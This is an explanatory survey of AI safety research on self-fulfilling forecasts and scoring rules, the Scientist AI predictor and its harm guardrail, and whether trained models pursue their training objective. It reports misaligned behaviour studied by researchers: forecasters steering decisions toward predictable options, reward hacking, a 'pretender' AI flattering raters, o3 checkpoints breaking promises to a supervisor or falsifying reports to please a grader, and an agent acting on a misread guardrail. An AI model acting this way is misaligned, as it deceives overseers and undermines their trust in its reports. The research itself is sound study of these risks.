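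Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the public can react in a way that leaves only one honest forecast, which does not get the best score. They also show that if the scoring rule is smooth and the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0.

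### How large the error can be

Let $G(p)$ be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the event has probability $p$. For the Brier loss, counted as a negative score, this is $-p(1-p)$. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives its error:

$$p-f(p)=\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}\,f'(p).$$

Here $f'(p)$ measures the forecast's influence, and $G''(p)$ is the weight the scoring rule puts on decisions with a threshold of $p$. The error is large when the forecast has a lot of influence and this weight is small compared with how fast the honest score rises.

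For the Brier loss, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $p-\tfrac12$, so the error is at most half of the greatest influence. Suppose that each percentage point added to a forecast adds half a point to the probability, and that the only honest forecast is 51%. The error can then be at most 25 points. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which gives the event a 75.5% chance, an error of 24.5 points. Its expected loss is 0.245, only slightly below the 0.250 of the honest forecast.

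Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes whose probabilities reacted linearly to the forecast, using 948 random reactions. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The theoretical limit on this distance was usually much higher.

For two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule with $G'(p)=e^{Kp}$. The ratio $G'/G''$ is then $1/K$ everywhere, so a large $K$ guarantees a small error. But a large $K$ also makes the rule weight accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. If a forecast's influence can be as high as 1 and the error must stay below one percentage point, $K$ has to be 100. The rule then puts about 17 million times as much weight on accuracy near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained on it would learn almost nothing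 about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of uneven weighting.

This rule also gives higher scores to higher honest forecasts, so the newspaper's AI would score best by printing roughly 90%. The mirror-image rule, with $G'(p)=-e^{-Kp}$, would favour roughly 10%. So whoever designs the rule also chooses whether the forecaster gains from a bank run.

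With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and $G$ is a bowl-shaped surface above it. The ratio of the slope to the curvature along a contour line equals the radius of the contour's bend. Keeping this ratio small everywhere would require every contour to bend as tightly as a small circle, which is impossible because the outer contours must go around the inner ones. The smallest error a designer can guarantee therefore shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence.

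### Training that ignores its own influence

All these errors come from a forecaster that takes its own influence into account when choosing an answer. Training can avoid them by holding the probability of the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast.

Suppose the newspaper prints 50%, records how often runs follow, and trains the next forecast to match. The forecast moves to 47.6%, then to 44.6%, and eventually settles at 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, the forecast climbs to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and neither was selected for its score. But whether the bank probably survives depends on the starting forecast, which may be an accident. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods also lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. They include gradient descent that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, and prediction markets in which every trader is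 small.

A suitable loss is not enough if developers later select models by their results. A newspaper that trains ten models this way and keeps the one with the best record may end up with one that exaggerates, because exaggeration improves the record. Hudson lists this kind of selection among the ways performative prediction could arise unintentionally. Another is for a model to search possible answers for the one with the highest expected score.

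### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast affects the world through what people do in response. A decision maker could therefore ask what would happen under each possible response and then choose one. Each forecast then assumes a particular response, so it doesn't change what would happen under that response, but it can still change which response the decision maker chooses.

Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to A and has an expected log loss of 0.69. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20% chance leads the decision maker to B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and has an expected loss of 0.56. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody finds out what A would have led to. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this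 if there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Designing a rule that treats outcomes differently would require knowing the decision maker's utilities.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. For each option, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. If two forecasters give A a 20% chance, the decision maker takes B and both receive zero. But if one switches to an honest 50%, the decision maker takes A. The honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.69 and the other's is 0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable option, because that raises every forecaster's score equally.

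Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option and all the forecasters are honest about that option. Among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the same incentive by accident. Forecasts about the rejected options can still be wrong. The options also have to be specific. If someone asks which restaurant they would enjoy most without saying what they would order, a forecaster can still influence their choice of dish.

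In a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models on a loss that accounted for their influence on the choice. The models learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable options, and the decision maker's utility soon stopped rising. With zero-sum training, utility continued to rise. Zero-sum training also removed most of the manipulation from models that had already learned it. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. The simulation relaxed this assumption only slightly, by randomly switching off parts of one network to produce two different forecasts.

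### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Zero-sum scoring cancels an incentive that forecasters would otherwise have, whereas Scientist AI is a proposal for a predictor that never acquires a preference about outcomes. *The Scientist AI*, an essay from Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero, compares such a predictor with the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

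Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in most detail. Its core is a model that estimates the probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$. The target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the training data and $P_0$ is a prior over possible causal models of the world, which favours short ones. The posterior gives more weight to the causal models that explain the data better. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so training would approximate it using a loss that reaches zero only at the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers do not depend on what they will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

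Ordinary language models learn to write what people write, including their mistakes and their attempts to persuade. In Scientist AI's training data, most text would instead be recorded as a claim that someone made, a step Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. For example, a company's announcement that its product is safe goes into the data as evidence that the company said so on a certain date (Lu and Bengio, 2026, in *AI Safety*). Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. During training, the predictor must also consider whether each claim is true, as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A user could then ask whether the product is safe, rather than what people would say about it.

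Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never uses the effects of deployed answers to reward, penalize or select a predictor. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and keeping whichever version had the best record after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and later records of those effects can go into a larger dataset for a new training run.

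Accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering events, as an example adapted from Bengio and colleagues shows. A counter starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward step, that becomes the true probability. It could bring the counter to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. But if upward and downward steps are equally probable under the prior, the exact posterior must treat them as mirror images. A predictor with this symmetry that favours upward steps at −3 must favour downward steps equally at +3, so it cannot steer towards +10 from both sides of zero. It could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which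 Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

Finally, a *guardrail* checks each answer before release. People specify a harmful event $H$, and the predictor estimates its probability if the system gives the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{answer})}{1-P(H\mid\text{answer})}-\ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{silence})}{1-P(H\mid\text{silence})}\;\ge\;\alpha.$$

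The guardrail can also check the actions of a separate AI agent. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with thresholds that people have set.

### Who picks among self-fulfilling answers?

The predictor in this design treats publishing a forecast as an action and estimates its effects. For the bank, it could estimate the chance of a run after each possible forecast, and these estimates would show that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. A surrounding program, the *scaffold*, rather than the predictor, would choose among them using written rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If a bank run counts as a harm, the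 newspaper would print 10%.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that any such choice leaves discretion that a capable system could learn to exploit. One older suggestion, asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, describes a situation that doesn't occur, because somebody does see it. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all of it, on any part of it or on no answer at all. Several sets may satisfy this condition, and the system would report the smallest.

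In Heitzig's example, a startup has a 40% chance of success if nobody makes a forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated updating from 40% leads down to 10%. A second version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives a range from 10% to 90%. This range treats the three forecasts equally, but the founder learns very little from it. Under Heitzig's rules, the system doesn't choose among the self-fulfilling forecasts, but the designer still has to choose between the two versions.

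### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, even if it stops before reaching the exact posterior:

1. The training loss has a single minimum, the posterior, which has no goals of its own.
2. The harms in question are hard to cause by accident. They would require many coordinated errors in which the predictor rates dangerous answers as safe.
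3. Among randomly initialized predictors with about the same loss, only a tiny fraction make such a pattern of errors.
4. Training receives no signal about the effects of answers, so it has no direct reason to favour that fraction.
5. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore small.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction at any level. The theorem states that at every step of training,

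$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the worst level of loss and training multiplies that fraction by 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the levels of loss and does not show that the fraction or the multiplier is small, so the conclusion depends on the third and fourth premises.

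For the third premise, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. To allow this, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given message and the errors were independent, the fraction that misjudged all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not require independence.

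But the argument for a tiny fraction depends on how closely the errors are related. If 1% of predictors fail to recognize one kind of gradual manipulation, and all 10,000 messages use it, then 1% of predictors misjudge every message. According to an appendix to the paper, the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

Neither number can be calculated directly. Researchers could refute the premise by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Randomly initialized networks almost never have the low losses that matter most, so simple sampling would reveal little about predictors at those levels.

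The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimate, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data contain too little about some hazard. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

### Objections that the paper answers

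Nearly all text outside mathematics and science would enter the data as claims. A predictor might therefore never learn what it means for a statement on other subjects to be true, and instead report what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many claims by different people in different languages, so a predictor that represents the fact explains the data more simply. They describe this as an assumption to be tested by experiment. It is weakest where many people share a mistake, since a common misconception can also explain many claims.

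Another objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable, as in the bank example. The reply is that its training data are fixed before it answers any questions, so its answers cannot lower its training loss by changing the world. It also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long plan harder to carry out.

A predictor could also hold beliefs that its answers do not reveal. The design requires it to reason through explicit statements and give each one a probability, so people can inspect the reasoning and training can penalize inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words. They rely on the argument that hidden aims would do serious harm only through a rare pattern of coordinated errors.

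Scientists also learn by running experiments, which a pure predictor cannot do. In the design, the scaffold can search databases, run programs and propose experiments, while the predictor only evaluates them. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions would violate the conditions of the safety argument.

Bengio and colleagues also list problems they leave unsolved. They state what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their argument does not cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves out attacks on the training data, groups of predictors that interact, and the safety of agents built around a predictor.

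### Outside criticism and early tests

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the plan, argues that honest answers can be dangerous in themselves. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might accurately describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can catch them only if the predictor's forecast includes what the agent might do and the definition of harm covers it.

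The same post argues that a system cannot discover what causes what from passive data, because when two things are correlated, either one could cause the other, or both could have a common cause. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that such a system would organize existing knowledge without making discoveries. The 2026 paper does not settle this dispute, since it requires data that eventually reveal as much about the causes as observation can. Records of other people's experiments would help, but answering a new question may require a new experiment.

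According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, critics also worry that the plan would be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing its main assumptions to future work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes one way a guardrail can fail, in a different system. An agent took a forecast of zero risk as proof that it had met all the conditions for filing a dispute, and filed it.

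### What people still have to choose

Scientist AI supplies probabilities and leaves value judgements to people, much as Jeffrey recommended for scientists. Lu and Bengio have people define the goals, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval.

The harm is difficult to define, and Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because the predictor is trained only to estimate the probability of the harm, not to avoid it. The definition still affects what the predictor learns, because the design requires training to include enough questions about that harm.

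The thresholds also reflect value judgements. With $\alpha=0.5$, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41, yet this answer adds 100 times as much expected harm. A designer who wanted to minimize expected harm would need a different rule. The design also relies on silence being the cautious option, which may be false for a patient who urgently needs a diagnosis.

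Someone must also choose what to ask the predictor. A regulator could use it to find the announcement least likely to start a bank run, and a speculator could use it to find the one most likely to. The guardrail would block the speculator's answer only if someone had included bank runs in the definition of harm.

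## Whether a trained system pursues its training objective

Suppose a developer finds a training objective that matches people's values exactly. A system trained on it could still end up pursuing something else. The argument has four steps:

1. Training moves a system towards settings with a low loss, or a high reward, on the training data.
2. Many different settings do equally well on those data.
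3. Some of them lead to different behaviour in other situations.
4. So the score on the training data does not determine how the system will behave elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it ran just as skilfully past a coin placed elsewhere. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The reward was correct, since the developers wanted the agent to collect the coin.

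### How well the premises hold

Training does not always reach a low loss. Huang, Xu and Li, for example, saw accuracy collapse late in reward training. In reinforcement learning, training also cannot reinforce good behavior that the policy never tries. Both problems make it less likely that the finished system pursues its training objective.

Varied data reduce the number of settings that do equally well. If the coin were elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always ran right would miss it there, and training would favour an agent that looked for the coin. But more variety does not eliminate a system that aims at whatever the grader rewards, because such a system scores at least as well as one with the intended aim, and scores better when the grader is wrong.

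One reply is that training does not pick at random among the settings that fit. It tends to find simple rules, or ones that the model was already likely to follow. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what this implies. For two dispositions $A$ and $B$ and training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ fit the data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. The reply may be right that the outcome is predictable, but the prediction has to come from the starting odds, which the objective does not set.

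Those odds need not favour the goal the developer intended. For example, running right is arguably a simpler rule than finding a coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that features that stand out drive how the agents generalize.

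Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that, for a language model, seeking a high score is simple in the sense that it is a single goal that applies everywhere. A *schemer*, which seeks high scores only to serve some long-term goal of its own, is simple in the same way, but it also needs to reason about when to stop seeking them. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might fade. On this view, simplicity favors seeking high scores for their own sake over scheming.

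Developers may also be able to use a model's starting odds to influence what it learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what the reward then strengthens. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives less than its actions, so developers might preserve good motives even in a model that trains on tasks rewarding greedy behaviour.

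### Three things "maximizes its objective" can mean

When people say that a system maximizes its training objective, they may mean any of these:

- **Selection:** the objective explains why training produced this system and not another.
- **As-if maximization:** the system acts as if it were maximizing the objective.
- **Pursuit:** the system represents the objective and aims at it.

Selection can hold without the other two. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. The objective explains why training produced that classifier, since some hospitals see more pneumonia than others. But at a new hospital, the classifier would not even act as if it were trying to predict pneumonia.

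A system can act as if it were maximizing its training objective without pursuing that objective. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-hacking, meaning unintended actions that earn a high reward. But he points out that the agent had no concept of a reward, so it cannot have been aiming at one.

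Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, which gives a general reason to expect such cases. In basic reinforcement learning, the reward only sets how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to an answer. The policy does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of a pattern that grabs trash whenever a trash detector responds near the centre of the system's view. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens this pattern, which involves trash and motor commands but not reward.

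Turner's argument shows that a system need not aim at reward, but it doesn't rule out that one will. A language model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning. If reasoning about the grader leads to higher-scoring answers, training strengthens that reasoning.

That seems to have happened in OpenAI's o3. Højmark and colleagues asked a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved late in training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

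A system that pursues reward won't necessarily behave as a reward maximizer would, because it can be wrong about what earns reward. Pursuing reward also doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In one of Meinke's examples, a model could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the expected test results, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.

### A helpful AI or a pretender

The same ambiguity affects a text predictor that developers turn into an assistant. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider the possibility that after reward training the model is still a predictor, but now predicts text under an added condition. They call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, and the Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training supports it. If developers reward helpfulness, the condition might be "This is a very helpful AI" or "This is an AI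 pretending to be helpful", because both fit the reward.

Suppose that before reward training, a model writes as a sincerely helpful AI 10% of the time, as an AI that only pretends to be helpful 1% of the time, and as some other character the rest of the time. Raters accept 90% of the answers from either AI and 20% of the rest. If we keep only the cases in which the same character writes ten answers and raters accept them all, the helpful AI's share rises from 10% to 91% and the pretender's from 1% to 9%. Selection removes almost all the other characters, but the helpful AI is still ten times as common as the pretender because raters accept their answers at the same rate.

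If the pretender also flatters the raters, so that they accept 95% of its answers, it becomes 22 times as common as the helpful AI among characters with 100 accepted answers in a row. Small errors by the raters can therefore matter more than the starting odds.

Some rewards correspond to a clear condition, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of a reward of 1 if a cat is in the camera's view and 0 if not. But if people reward images for being beautiful, the model could learn to aim at beauty, at the raters' particular tastes, or at what somebody seeking the raters' approval would produce. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. This controls how much each judgement counts, but it would not distinguish between two AIs whose answers look the same to the raters.

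The conditioning hypothesis may also be false. Hubinger and colleagues note that reward-trained models lose variety in a way that exact conditioning would not cause, so they may differ from conditioned predictors in other ways. Even if the hypothesis is true, a model that predicts the pretender would act much like the pretender, whether or not the model has aims of its own.

### Measuring reward-seeking

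The most direct evidence of trained systems pursuing their training objective comes from the experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

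Ordinary tests cannot detect whether a model pursues its training objective when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader rewards something else is not reliable either, because the model may suspect a test. One model wrote that it would follow users' wishes because graders would reward doing so.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. Some described what OpenAI's grader rewards, and others described what another authority wants, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, while the leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

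$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$. $G_f$ means that the grader wants $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority wants the opposite. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the other authority.

The method needs the second authority because models may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial without the second authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed, and started using comprehensions.

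To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

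They then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew as training went on, while the gaps between those other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

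| What the invented documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

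These results support the view that a trained system pursues its training objective, because the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. They do not show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The grader in the documents was fictional, so the experiment shows a tendency to follow graders in general, which is not quite the same as aiming at the reward used to train o3. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

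Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness of a grader does not by itself mean that a model pursues reward, but when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to earn reward.

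### Why reward-seeking might spread

A habit that works on many tasks gets more reinforcement than a habit that works on one. Suppose each task has its own successful habit, which starts a million times as strong as thinking about the grader. Each round of training on a task doubles the strength of both that task's habit and thinking about the grader. After 30 rounds on a single task, the habit is still a million times as strong. But if the 30 rounds are split equally among three tasks, thinking about the grader doubles 30 times and each habit only ten times, so thinking about the grader ends up about as strong as each habit.

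The calculation assumes that the model thinks about the grader often enough for training to reinforce this habit, and that reinforcing it on one task strengthens it on the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* raises the second condition. The post uses a more careful toy model and also finds that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very unlikely at first.

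Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to identify the pressures that favor misaligned traits, so that developers can address the root cause. The framework can explain why training selects for a trait, but a separate test, like the one on o3, has to show whether that trait is pursuit of the training objective.

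Reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3's public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no increase. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which part of o3's training caused the increase there.

### What training teaches besides its target

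Developers may not know what their reward model reinforces. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) recover this from a series of training checkpoints. A language model reads how answers change during training and proposes descriptions of the change, such as "more concise". The program keeps the description that best explains the reward, then looks for another that explains the reward that remains unexplained. Other language models check that each description is clear enough to use for scoring answers.

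The resulting short lists captured over 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In a case study on safety training, they also revealed an unintended incentive for the model to become more willing to discuss illegal acts. These results are evidence about what training selects for and, because the method tracks changes in the model's answers, about how the model acts. They cannot show that the model pursues its training objective, because the method uses only answers and rewards.

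Training on one value can also change others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that making models more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained separate copies of four open models, each on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, using either preference pairs or example answers. They tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

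Comparing the wording of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. So the side effects of training depend partly on how the model already represents values, which a developer cannot learn from the written list. The scenarios measure what models do, so the results are relevant to whether a model acts as if it were maximizing an objective, but they do not settle whether it pursues that objective.

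Training can also have good side effects. OpenAI reported in 2026 that adding a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved a model on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward-hacking. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

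A model with good values and a reward-seeker that had learned what graders look for would both improve on these evaluations. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only a reward-seeker's beliefs about what graders check. They cite earlier experiments in which alignment training generalized less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers could check for this by measuring the grader gap before and after such training. A model that had only learned what graders want should still change its behaviour when its beliefs about them change.
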